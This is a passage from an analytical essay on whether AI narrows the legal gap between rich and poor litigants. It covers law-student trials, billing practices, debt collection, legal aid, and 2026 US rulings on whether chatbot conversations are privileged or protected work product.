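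Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that clients pay lawyers for outcomes, such as a favourable settlement, and not for motions and briefs. If both sides produce more and better documents, the outcome may stay the same and cost as much as ever. They cite discovery as a precedent. Digital search made documents easier to review, but the number of documents also grew greatly, and lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by demanding or handing over too many. Average litigation costs at Fortune 200 companies rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, though Curl and his co-authors accept that the evidence is too thin to show that digitization caused the increase. Something similar may be starting with AI, as federal cases handled by lawyers now have 23 percent more early docket entries than before.

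The argument is weaker for the early steps of a case, where the value of a tenant's filing doesn't depend on the quality of the landlord's. An answer filed on time prevents a default judgment however good the landlord's papers are, and a defective notice is defective however well the landlord argues. AI's help with these steps should keep most of its value when landlords also use AI, though its help with a contested motion may not.

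### Trials with law students

Researchers have run more trials of legal AI on law students than on people without legal training. In Choi and Schwarcz (2023), *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, students took law exams with and without GPT-4. The model helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays, and its effect depended heavily on how good the student already was.

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested more realistic tasks. In the summer of 2023 they gave 60 students several hours of training with GPT-4. The students then drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a memo to a client, using AI on some tasks, chosen at random. AI saved time on every task but hardly changed the grades, with effects ranging from −0.07 to +0.24 on a four-point scale.

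Newer tools also improved quality. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering, with Vincent AI, a product that draws on legal sources. According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, each law student did two assignments with each tool and two without AI. The assignments were typical of a junior lawyer's work and included a persuasive letter, a motion and an analysis of a complaint. Two law firms and two law schools paid for the trial, and the makers of both tools provided free access.

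Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial that also tested whether AI weakens students' own reasoning. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's blog post, students had 75 minutes to summarize an unfamiliar legal rule from five sources, and half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the students then applied the rule to new facts without AI. Those who had used AI earlier did better at this too, apparently because they had started with a better summary.

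| AI tool | Students | Time needed | Quality of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 60 | 12–32% less on all four tasks | Little change |
| o1-preview | 127 | 12–28% less on five of six tasks | 10–28% better on four of six |
| Vincent AI | The same 127 | 14–37% less on five of six tasks | 8–15% better on four of six |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 100 | Less on the summary | 50–70% better on the summary |

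All four tools are now old, so the gains are probably larger today.

Weaker students tended to gain most. In the GPT-4 trial, the quality of their work improved most on the tasks where AI helped, though AI saved everyone about the same amount of time. At the end of the 2026 trial, everyone had 20 minutes to revise a memo with AI. Weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse.

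People without lawyers know the least about the law, but they may not gain the most from AI. If they did, that would support Shah and Levy's view that lawyers have less to gain. Even the weakest law student knows what a complaint is for and can recognize some wrong answers, which a lay person may not. In the small Chinese experiment, law students also gave an AI assistant more of the key facts than other students did. And a lawyer with a strong draft can reject a bad revision, which was harder to do in 20 minutes. Nobody seems to have run a direct test, in which lawyers and lay people would handle the same case with and without AI.

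Results for AI working alone suggest that lawyers may keep an advantage on complicated work. Zhang and colleagues report that in a test by the legal AI company Harvey, the best model met every requirement on about 25 percent of tasks in October 2026, up from about 7 percent in May. In a separate run of the same test, a model met about 83 percent of the individual requirements. A lawyer can often supply what the model missed, whereas a tenant may not know that anything is missing. But an answer to an eviction suit is much simpler than most of the work tested, and the advantage may not last if models keep improving at this pace.

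### Whether clients pay less

The gap also depends on who keeps the savings when lawyers work faster. In the earlier debt example without a rule, the wealthy defendant's lead over the poor one grew from $100 to $700 when the lawyer passed on the whole saving.

How a lawyer bills makes a large difference to how much clients save when AI speeds up the work. Clio's *Why Working Faster Isn't Making Your Solo Practice More Profitable* describes an estate plan that takes 30 hours at $250 an hour and costs the client $7,500. If AI saves 40 percent of the time, the bill falls to $4,500. With a fixed fee of $7,500, the lawyer keeps the $3,000 difference. Clio, which sells software to law firms, recommends fixed fees for this reason and advises lawyers to base them on how long the work used to take.

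In Clio's 2026 survey, 71 percent of lawyers who practise alone used AI, and half of all lawyers who practise alone billed only by the hour, down from 55 percent in 2019. Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* reports that 86 percent had not changed their pricing since they began using AI. Clients may still have saved money, because a lawyer who charges the same hourly rate for fewer hours has cut the price, though one who charges the same fixed fee has not. Only 32 percent of these lawyers said AI had raised their revenue, so some of the time saved may well have lowered clients' bills or shortened lawyers' working days.

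Hourly billing is less common in the UK and Ireland. It covers 32 percent of matters there, while fixed fees cover 53 percent, according to Legal Futures' *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026*. Savings from AI are therefore less likely to reach clients automatically, although clients can compare fixed quotes more easily.

Most large companies had not received a share of the savings from AI by 2025, although they should be well placed to demand one. Everlaw's *Generative AI's Growing Strategic Value for Corporate Law Departments* found that 59 percent of companies' in-house legal staff did not know whether their outside law firms used AI on their work. According to Best Law Firms' *The Disconnect in Legal AI Is Real*, six in ten had seen no savings in time or money, and only 13 percent had noticed fewer billable hours on particular tasks. Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Rates Report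 2026* (2025) shows that law firms' rates rose 7.4 percent in 2025, while inflation was 2.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue grew 13 percent at the 100 largest US firms, while billable hours hardly changed in a sample of half of them.

Zhang and colleagues explain how cheaper legal work can raise prices at the top of the market. Suppose an expensive firm has 100 possible clients who each need an hour of work. Half would pay up to $1,000 and half up to $600. The firm charges $600, because that earns it $60,000, while charging $1,000 would earn it $50,000. Then AI helps cheaper rivals win 30 of the clients who would pay only up to $600. Charging $600 now earns the firm only $42,000, so it does better by charging $1,000. This may not be what has happened, since large firms' rates were rising at least twice as fast as inflation long before they used AI. But the example shows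 why good cheap alternatives may not lower the price of the best lawyers.

For people of modest means, the costs of small firms matter more. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Clio in which lawyers did 2.3 hours of billable work in an average eight-hour day and collected payment for 1.6. At the average rate of $260 an hour, that is $416 a day before rent and staff costs. If AI cut the legal work by 30 percent, it would free only about 40 minutes a day. Lawyers spend much of the other 5.7 hours finding clients, doing paperwork and collecting payments, so AI may lower their prices more by helping with those tasks.

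Cheaper work could also lead lawyers to accept cases that were once too small to be worth their time. In Clio's survey, 43 percent of lawyers who practise alone said AI had let them take on more work, but that could mean smaller cases or more cases of the usual size. There is no good evidence yet that lawyers for eviction or debt cases have become cheaper or easier to find.

### Debt collectors and landlords

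Debt collectors gain from automation in a different way, because they seldom face an opponent. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to only 6 percent of debt collection lawsuits, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). When a defendant does not respond, the court is supposed to check the papers before it grants a default judgment. Its staff receive up to 30,000 of these requests a year, and staff attorneys have about four minutes to check each file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen requirements.

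Worledge and colleagues audited 188 of these judgments, all won by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and collect on them. The court should have refused to grant 4 percent of the judgments, for example because the debt was too old, and should have reduced the amount in another 10 percent. A further 32 percent had errors that the debt buyer should have corrected before the court granted judgment. If the 4 percent rate held for all 30,000 requests, about 1,200 people a year would lose cases that the court should have thrown out.

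For a collector who can already win with defective papers, the main gain from AI is a lower cost per case, which makes smaller debts worth suing over. All the inputs in the example below are invented. The collector recovers an average of 40 cents for every dollar claimed, and AI cuts the cost of preparing a case from $50 to $10 and the cost of fighting a defendant who responds from $300 to $150. In the last column, AI also raises the share of defendants who respond from 6 percent to 30 percent.

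| Average cost per lawsuit | Before AI | AI for the collector only | AI for both sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filing fee | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Preparing the case | $50 | $10 | $10 |
| Fighting defendants who respond | $18 | $9 | $45 |
| Total | $268 | $219 | $255 |
| Smallest debt worth suing over | $670 | $548 | $638 |

On cost alone, the collector still gains when both sides have AI. But the last column assumes that recoveries stay at 40 cents. If a third of the defendants who respond defeat the claim, recoveries fall to about 37 cents, and the smallest debt worth suing over rises to about $694, more than before AI. In bulk litigation, the share of defendants who respond may therefore matter more than which side has the better tool.

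There is little evidence about debt collectors' use of AI. Tashea, in his response to Shah and Levy published by Georgetown Law, cites studies of state courts in which corporate filers use AI, especially in debt collection. Worledge and colleagues say only that AI may increase the number of filings. Debt lawsuits were already growing without AI, from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, according to Curl and colleagues. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the recent growth is due to AI. There seems to be no comparable evidence about landlords, although large landlords that file many similar eviction cases have much the same reasons to automate.

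Courts can use AI to offset some of this advantage. The Los Angeles tool for checking default judgments assesses each requirement and points to the supporting passage in the file. Worledge and colleagues tested it with 66 law students. Students who used it were 6.0 percent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 percent faster.

### Legal aid lawyers

Legal aid is the clearest case in which a human intermediary can pass AI's benefits on to poor people. The client gets a licensed lawyer, and the confidentiality that comes with one, without paying for either or needing to know what to ask a chatbot.

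Legal aid groups adopted AI early. Everlaw's *88% of Legal Aid Professionals See AI as Key*, a 2025 survey of 112 legal aid professionals, found that 74 percent of organizations already used it, twice the rate in the wider profession. Everlaw sells legal software, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 legal aid staff access to paid AI tools for one to two months and offered a randomly chosen group extra support, such as office hours and examples from colleagues. Afterwards, 90 percent said they were more productive, but Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap* notes that only a quarter reported a medium or high increase. These figures reflect people's impressions of their own work. Everyone had AI, so the random assignment can show only whether the extra support helped.

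Even a solid gain in productivity would leave many people without help. Suppose drafting and research take half of a legal aid lawyer's time and AI cuts that time by a quarter, while interviews, hearings and negotiations in the court hallway take as long as before. The lawyer saves an eighth of the working day and can take on about 14 percent more clients. Groups funded by the Legal Services Corporation could then help 58 of every 100 eligible people who come to them, instead of 51, though a cut in federal funding could easily cancel that gain.

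Chien and Kim therefore see more promise in tools that legal aid lawyers design and supervise but clients use directly. These tools could serve many more people because a lawyer would not have to handle each case. They would also come closer to what licensing laws may forbid. Chien and Kim suggest that regulators allow supervised experiments and that someone certify good tools.

Another possibility is to give AI to helpers who are not lawyers. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people with public benefits such as Medicaid and food assistance. In a randomized trial, the chatbot improved the accuracy of their answers by an average of 40 percent, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. But in a 14-week pilot, caseworkers tended to use it less over time.

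### Two tiers of tools

Drew Simshaw, an American law professor, warned in 2022 that AI could create a two-tier system of legal services, in which people with money have lawyers who use AI well and everyone else gets inferior automated help. Rachel Paterson, a student researcher at Canada's National Self-Represented Litigants Project, described law firms' AI as much more sophisticated and expensive than anything available to the public, and expected the divide to grow. Slaw's *The Inevitability of AI in Court* adds that courts may widen the divide. Some Canadian judges have declined to read self-represented litigants' papers because AI wrote them, while lawyers may use their own tools unnoticed where courts do not require disclosure.

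AI sold to large law firms still costs much more than consumer chatbots, which have free versions and standard paid subscriptions at about $20 a month. Vendors often negotiate prices with the firms privately, so an exact comparison is difficult.

The difference in quality is smaller than Paterson's description suggests. In the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, the general-purpose model improved students' work more than the specialized legal product did. The legal product was more reliable, producing three invented facts or sources across all the assignments while the general model produced 11, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). General models have improved much since then. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports a 2026 comparison in which AI did better than law professors. A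 tenant using a free chatbot may not get the strongest model, but hers is probably much better than what a law firm could buy in 2024.

Lawyers also differ in the AI tools they use. About 47 percent of lawyers who practise alone rely on consumer tools such as ChatGPT or Claude, according to Clio, while larger firms are more likely to use specialized ones. A person of modest means who hires a lawyer may therefore be paying someone who uses the same chatbot the client has at home. However, the richest firms are not clearly ahead in integrating AI. Among 41 large firms that Zhang and colleagues examined, those whose junior lawyers rated AI as best integrated earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, while those in the lowest of the four rating groups earned $1.61 million. The relationship is fairly weak, but it is the opposite of what a simple two-tier account implies. One possible reason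 is that clients with the most valuable cases forbid their lawyers to use AI on those cases.

Specialized tools still have some practical advantages. They can draw on legal databases that the public has to pay for and work directly with a firm's case files. Their terms also tend to offer better security and privacy protections. LawNext's *At the Inaugural AI for Legal Aid Summit, a Call to Arms* (2025) reports that a keynote speaker at the 2025 conference urged organizations to avoid consumer tools such as ChatGPT and choose professional ones with strong protections of this kind. A better model does not remove this difference, and some court orders now require such protections by contract before anyone uploads confidential case material.

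## Checking who is protected when a chat becomes evidence

A litigant can demand an opponent's chatbot conversations from the opponent in discovery, or from the company that runs the chatbot with a subpoena (a legally binding demand for evidence). In a criminal case, the police can also seize them with a search warrant. On 10 February 2026, two federal judges ruled on such conversations. A company executive with lawyers at a leading firm failed to keep his conversations private, while a woman suing her employer without a lawyer succeeded.

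### An executive's 31 documents

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive of several companies, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write reports on arguments he might make in his defence. When the FBI arrested him in November 2025, agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges.

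In *United States v. Heppner*, Heppner's lawyers claimed both attorney-client privilege and work product protection for documents he had made with Claude. They argued that he had typed in things they had told him, made the documents in order to talk to them, and later given them the results. But they conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected both claims.

To decide whether the exchanges were privileged, Rakoff asked whether they were between a client and a lawyer, were confidential, and were for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer, and he thought that alone ruled out privilege. Some commentators had argued that this shouldn't matter because a chatbot is like a word processor. He replied that typing something into a word processor does not make it privileged either. Privileges depend on a trusting human relationship, in this case with a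 licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline.

The exchanges were not confidential because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected what they typed and what Claude answered, used both for training, and might disclose them to others, including government regulators. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. If Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he waived the privilege by sharing it with Anthropic.

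Rakoff called the question of purpose a closer one. Since Heppner had acted on his own, it depended on whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it said it could not do so formally and recommended a lawyer. That reply is a weak reason to conclude that Heppner did not want legal advice, because a man who asks a chatbot to plan his defence wants legal advice even if the chatbot disclaims giving it. AI companies probably include such disclaimers partly because of licensing laws. If so, licensing laws are tightening another rule that favours human intermediaries.

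Heppner gave the documents to his lawyers afterwards, but that did not make them privileged. An unprivileged document does not become privileged when a client sends it to a lawyer, because otherwise anyone could hide old records that way.

The work product claim failed because, under the precedents Rakoff followed, the protection covers material prepared "by or at the behest of counsel". Heppner had prepared the documents himself, and his lawyers conceded that the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time. A federal criminal rule shields documents that defendants make for their own defence, but only when prosecutors request them in discovery, and agents had seized Heppner's with a warrant.

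A privilege newsletter from the large law firm McGuireWoods, *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026), called the work product ruling surprising. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that makes AI for courts, criticized the whole decision for treating Claude as a person. They think a court should ask whether the information was protected before Heppner typed it into Claude, and then whether doing so created a real risk that somebody would testify about it or pass it on.

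Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, defend Rakoff. Researchers have made AI models reproduce passages from their training data, so a company that trains on users' chats creates a risk, probably very small, that a stranger will see those chats. They also argue that Rakoff could not easily depart from his appeals court's precedents on work product.

The critics have the better argument on confidentiality. Langan and colleagues accept that email and cloud storage companies reserve similar rights to hand over data, and courts do not usually find that a client waives privilege by emailing a lawyer. Anthropic's policy of January 2026 also lets users opt out of training. But winning this point would have protected only what Heppner's lawyers had told him, not his own questions and Claude's answers, because those did not involve a lawyer.

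### AI used at a lawyer's direction

Rakoff allowed that Claude "might arguably" have functioned like a highly trained professional acting as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use it. He cited *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 ruling in which the federal appeals court in New York extended privilege to an accountant who worked for a law firm. A lawyer may need an accountant to understand a client's finances, much as a lawyer may need an interpreter for a client who speaks another language. What the client tells the accountant is then part of the conversation with the lawyer. Privilege does not apply if the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's.

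The analogy fits some uses of AI better than others. If a lawyer asks a client to have an AI tool put five years of emails in order and summarize them, the tool is helping the lawyer understand the facts, as the accountant did. If the lawyer instead tells the client to ask Claude what defences he has, the client is getting the chatbot's own advice, and the analogy is much weaker.

A lawyer's direction also doesn't make a chat confidential. By Rakoff's reasoning, a client who used a free account on standard terms might still lose the privilege, so a careful lawyer would choose an enterprise AI tool. According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, the most important scenario, in which a client uses enterprise AI at a lawyer's direction, remains unresolved. Work product protection is more secure here, since the client would be preparing the material at the lawyer's request.

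Somebody who already has a lawyer can get this direction for very little money. An email that takes the lawyer 12 minutes to write would cost $60 at $300 an hour. A self-represented litigant can get it only by hiring a lawyer, although a legal aid lawyer could presumably give a client the same direction for free.

### Self-represented litigants in civil cases

Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment discrimination suit against Gilbarco because her lawyer had withdrawn. The company's lawyers questioned her at length about AI in her deposition, then asked the court to make her hand over everything about her use of it in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Patti (2026) refused and wrote that the company's "preoccupation with Plaintiff's use of AI needs to abate". Patti held that the request came too late, that the material was irrelevant or not worth the trouble,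 and that work product protection covered it anyway. The lateness alone was enough to defeat most of the motion, so other courts may give the rest of the reasoning less weight.

Seven weeks later, Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) gave a fuller explanation in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, in which Archie Morgan, who had no lawyer, was suing V2X for discrimination. The judge began with the text of Rule 26(b)(3), which governs work product in federal civil cases. Part (A) covers documents prepared in anticipation of litigation "by or for another party or its representative", which plainly includes a party who works alone. Before 1970 some courts protected only what lawyers had prepared, and an amendment that year extended the protection to the parties.

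*Heppner* was a criminal case, so this text did not apply to it. Dominguez Braswell also pointed out that Heppner had acted separately from his lawyers, whereas a self-represented litigant is both the party and the advocate. Protecting AI material only where a lawyer was involved would further disadvantage people without lawyers, even though courts hold them to the same standards as everyone else.

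Both magistrate judges decided that using a chatbot did not waive work product protection. A party waives that protection by showing the material to an opponent or by making it much more likely that an opponent will get it. An AI company is not an opponent, and Patti wrote that chatbots "are tools, not persons". Dominguez Braswell compared chats to emails, which people can reasonably expect to be private even though a company stores them. The comparison comes from cases about police searches, a different area of law, and privilege is easier to lose than work product protection. Even so, the comparison makes Rakoff's reliance on the privacy policy look too strict.

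An opponent can still obtain work product by showing a substantial need for it, and the extra protection for opinions and legal theories, in part (B) of the rule, mentions only a party's "attorney or other representative". One reason to treat lawyers and parties differently is the Supreme Court's wish to let lawyers write freely. A practical reason is that a party is usually a witness whose state of mind may matter to the case, whereas a lawyer's opinions are rarely evidence. In some employment disputes, a court has to decide what the employee honestly believed when she complained.

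Dominguez Braswell accepted that only lawyers and other representatives get this extra protection. Patti quoted with approval a passage from Warner's own brief that claimed the protection for her. Whether a self-represented litigant counts as her own "representative" is therefore still open. Suppose a tenant's chat ranks her possible defences and also contains the only written account of a talk with a building manager who has since died. A judge might order her to hand over the account. The judge would have to black out a ranking written by a lawyer, but might not have to black out the tenant's own.

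The protection also covers only the document, not the facts in it. The landlord's lawyer can still ask the tenant under oath whether she spent the rent money, and she has to answer truthfully. Keeping the chat private mainly prevents the lawyer from quoting what the tenant wrote in it.

In the *Warner* order, Patti also examined two reports on internal investigations that Gilbarco had withheld, and let the company continue to withhold them. Patti refused both sides access to each other's thinking, but their material was not equally protected. The company's reports had both privilege and work product protection, while Warner's chats had only work product protection. The chats would have been at risk if an opponent had shown a substantial need for them, whereas privilege has no such exception.

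### Rulings since the spring

By the summer of 2026, courts had issued at least eight opinions on AI chats and related questions, according to *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a survey by the law firm Baker Donelson. Most of the civil opinions followed *Morgan*. A New Mexico judge followed it in *Tym v. Cerno*, though "at this time and for this case only".

In *Assini v. Hayward*, a dispute over a lending company, the plaintiffs tried the other way of getting chats. They subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and answers that John Recchio, a self-represented defendant, had used for court papers or that mentioned the case. Fischer (2026) followed *Morgan* and cancelled the subpoena, but warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation and could lead to sanctions. To get the subpoena cancelled, Recchio had to know that he could challenge one addressed to someone else.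 Fischer denied his second, urgent motion for the same purpose because he had not proved that he served the papers as the court had directed.

A Texas case suggests that clients with lawyers can also protect chats they started on their own initiative. In *Tate Group v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a judge privately read an executive's ChatGPT conversations about his company's lawsuit and protected most of them. Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) explains that a non-lawyer's chats can be protected under the Texas rules if he prepared them for litigation. ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the executive then had to identify every document from the other side that he had given to the chatbot.

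In October 2026 a federal court in Florida took a more cautious view in *Fontainebleau Florida Hotel v. Boteach*. The law firm Crowell (2026) reports that the court accepted that chats can be work product even if no lawyer directed them, but refused to protect a defendant's AI conversations as a class. The defendant had to show that he had prepared each document for litigation. A law firm can give this job to a junior employee, but a self-represented litigant with 150 chats would need ten hours to describe them at four minutes each.

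| Case (2026) | Who used AI | Did the court protect the chats? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Warner*, February, federal court in Michigan | Self-represented plaintiff | Yes |
| *Heppner*, February, federal court in New York | Criminal defendant with lawyers, acting alone | No |
| *Morgan*, March, federal court in Colorado | Self-represented plaintiff | Yes, but not the name of the tool |
| *Tym*, April, federal court in New Mexico | Self-represented plaintiff | Yes |
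| *Tate Group*, June, Texas state court | Company executive | Mostly |
| *Assini*, June, New York state court | Self-represented defendant | Yes |
| *Fontainebleau*, October, federal court in Florida | Defendant in a civil case | Only with proof for each document |

None of these rulings binds other courts. Baker Donelson had found no appeals court decision by the summer, and the later rulings, through early December 2026, also came from trial courts.

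Some uses of AI fall outside the protection. Charlotin's *AI Discovery*, a database of rulings on the subject, describes a self-represented plaintiff, Littiece Jones, who consulted ChatGPT while Delta Air Lines' lawyers questioned her under oath. She claimed attorney-client privilege, although she had no attorney, and refused to say whether she was typing in their questions. The court told her to answer without AI.

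Protection is also limited for parties who can afford expert witnesses. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a court ordered the production of an expert's AI prompts, because the other side may examine how an expert reached her conclusions. A federal district judge has also ruled that the prompts an expert's team uses to choose documents for her are part of the basis for her opinions, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026).

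In the view of one British tribunal, even a client with a human lawyer can lose confidentiality and privilege if the lawyer uses the wrong type of AI tool. Charlotin quotes a November 2025 decision, *Munir*, in which the Upper Tribunal remarked that a lawyer who puts a client's letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT makes them public and waives privilege. The tribunal considered closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot safe. Its remark about open tools exaggerates what happens to a chat, which the company stores but does not publish.

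### One chat, five people

Suppose a bookkeeper tells a free chatbot that she took $3,000 from her employer's account to pay her rent, has returned half of it, and thinks the employer owes her overtime. She asks what defences she has. The employer could sue her for the money, and the police could investigate her for theft. The table compares how US law treats five people who send this exact message.

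| Who sends the message | Attorney-client privilege | Work product protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client whose lawyer told her to use AI | Possible but untested, and doubtful with a free tool | Very likely |
| Client with a lawyer, acting alone | No | Likely in a civil case, but not in a criminal case that follows *Heppner* |
| Self-represented party in a civil case | No | Likely, though perhaps not the extra protection for her opinions |
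| Someone asking before any dispute | No | No, unless she already expects a lawsuit |
| Criminal suspect without a lawyer | No | Unlikely, but untested |

Protection for a client acting alone is less certain than the table suggests. The text of Rule 26(b)(3) protects any party, with or without a lawyer, and the *Tate Group* and *Fontainebleau* rulings support protecting her. But Dominguez Braswell distinguished *Heppner* partly because the defendant had acted apart from his lawyers, and a civil client who consults a chatbot without telling her lawyer does the same.

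People who ask for advice early are the most exposed, because work product protection applies only if they expect litigation. Texas Lawbook describes a hypothetical business owner who, trying to be careful, uses a chatbot on the night of an accident to write down what happened. Opposing counsel later uses the document as a key piece of evidence. The tenant in California probably has a better claim to protection, since she received an eviction notice before she described her case to the chatbot. If she had asked it months earlier whether she could withhold rent over the broken heating, that chat would be much harder to protect.

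A suspect is in the worst position because the police can use a warrant. A poor defendant has a right to a free lawyer, but generally only once formal proceedings start, and a frightened suspect may well turn to a chatbot before then. A suspect could argue, as in *Morgan*, that someone without a lawyer is her own advocate, but no court seems to have ruled on that in a criminal case. In June 2026, defence lawyers in New York asked a court to cancel a government subpoena to OpenAI for their client's chats, arguing that the chats would reveal what he had discussed with his lawyers, according to Inner City Press (2026), a small news site.

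Protection depended on whether the case was civil or criminal, whether the person already expected litigation, and whether a lawyer had asked for the work. Heppner had expensive lawyers and lost, while Warner, Morgan and Recchio had none and won, so wealth alone does not explain the results.

But people with money can avoid this exposure. If the bookkeeper asked a lawyer the same question instead of a chatbot, privilege would cover the conversation in both civil and criminal cases, whether or not anybody had threatened to sue. At $300 an hour, a half-hour conversation costs $150. In the British survey of people with legal disputes, users most often asked chatbots about their rights and options, and people tend to ask such questions early. Proposals for an AI privilege matter mainly for these early questions, because civil courts already tend to protect what a litigant writes later.

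### How often opponents ask for chats

Reported disputes over chats are still rare. Charlotin's database of these rulings listed eight decisions in the spring of 2026, while his database of invented material in court papers had passed 2,300 cases by November. Most known demands for self-represented people's chats come from employers and business opponents, and none of the rulings described here arose from an eviction or debt collection suit. A debt collector who expects to win by default has no reason to request evidence.

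The real number of demands must be higher, because courts issue no ruling when a litigant hands over her chats without objecting. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on the "growing number of Americans" whose private chats have become public in court. Demands could also spread quickly, since a lawyer only has to add a line to the standard list of documents that the other side must produce.

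The protection in *Warner* and *Morgan* helps only people who know they can claim it. Suppose one in 50 self-represented litigants who used a chatbot receives a demand for the chat, half of those hand it over because they don't know they may refuse, and each loses $2,000 as a result. The average loss is $20 per user. These numbers are invented, but a confidentiality rule that opponents seldom use would have to do great damage in each case to cancel much of AI's benefit. Someone who knows about the risk may also get worse advice because she leaves an embarrassing fact out of her question.

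### Putting an opponent's documents into AI

In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell protected Archie Morgan's own preparation but restricted what he could do with confidential documents from V2X. Morgan had complained that the company was withholding an insurance policy, already four months overdue, until he accepted limits on AI and named the tool he used. He called this an unfair technological gap, because the company's law firm had its own AI systems. V2X gave him the policy before the court could hear the complaint, but still asked for the restrictions afterwards.

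The two sides proposed different terms for the protective order. Morgan wanted to allow any secure, closed system whose provider could not train on the documents or have staff read them. The judge found this too loose, but also observed that the company's version seemed to fit its own contracts with AI providers. The final order forbids both sides to put confidential information into an AI tool unless:

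- the provider's contract forbids it to store or use what they enter to train or improve its model;
- the contract forbids the provider to disclose the information to anyone else, except where the service cannot run without it, and then only to companies with equally strict duties;
- the contract lets the user have all the confidential information deleted on request; and
- the user keeps written proof of these terms.

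Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* calls this the most detailed framework of its kind. Morgan also had ten days to name every AI tool he had used with confidential documents. He had argued that naming them would reveal his strategy but had not explained how, and V2X had a good reason to ask where its documents had gone.

Dominguez Braswell accepted that the order would rule out most or all mainstream free and low-cost tools for this purpose, putting self-represented litigants at a disadvantage. Tools that meet the conditions may be sold only to organizations, or may cost more than these litigants are likely to pay. In a footnote, the judge asked how people who cannot afford better AI will "keep up" as large firms spend thousands of dollars on it, but did not answer the question.

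The order lets Morgan use any chatbot for legal research, drafting and documents that are not confidential. But each side marks its own documents as confidential, so a company that marks nearly all of its documents can keep a self-represented litigant from using AI on them. Dominguez Braswell warned the parties against marking too much, but Morgan would have to notice it and challenge it.

Five days earlier, a Kansas court had gone further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a class action over chemical injuries in which the plaintiffs had lawyers. eDiscovery Today's *Access to Open AI Tools for Reviewing Discovery Materials Denied by Court* (2026) reports that the order bars using open AI tools, which learn from what users enter, on any discovery material, even documents not marked confidential. It allows closed tools that meet basic security requirements. Anyone who wants to use AI on discovery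 material must also give written notice first, according to Law360's *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools* (2026).

The plaintiffs objected that this would raise their costs. Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell rejected this because they had given no figures, and accepted the defendants' argument that the rule put the same burden on both sides. But the cost falls harder on an individual with one case than on a law firm, which can spread the price of a closed tool over many. Mitchell's stronger argument for the rule was that companies might hand over fewer documents, or black out more, if they feared the documents would end up in an open tool. That would hurt anyone who depends on the other side's records.

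Courts do not always add such terms. In *Litton v. Roblox*, a California magistrate judge rejected the extra AI restrictions the defendants proposed because the court's standing order already dealt with AI tools, as eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026) explains.

The newest ruling shows that paying for a better account may not be enough. Alan Tillman, who is defending himself against a trademark suit by Airbnb, kept the company's confidential files on his own computer and let Codex, an AI agent from OpenAI, read the folder. Before anyone submitted confidential files to an AI tool, the protective order required written certification that the tool was secure and that the user could delete the files from it. Tillman gave none because he believed he had uploaded nothing. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*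 (Robinson, 2026) reports that Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland held on 2 December 2026 that giving the agent access to the files was the same as submitting them.

Tillman had at least a business-level account throughout the federal case, but he told Airbnb that he could not certify what OpenAI did with its stored copies and backups. A large law firm might persuade a provider to make a written promise about those copies, but a single customer has little chance. Wieland permanently barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay the company's reasonable expenses for the sanctions motion, which would be $6,000 if Airbnb's lawyers spent 20 hours on it at $300 an hour. She refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case or to strike the papers he had written with it.

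### What compliance costs one person

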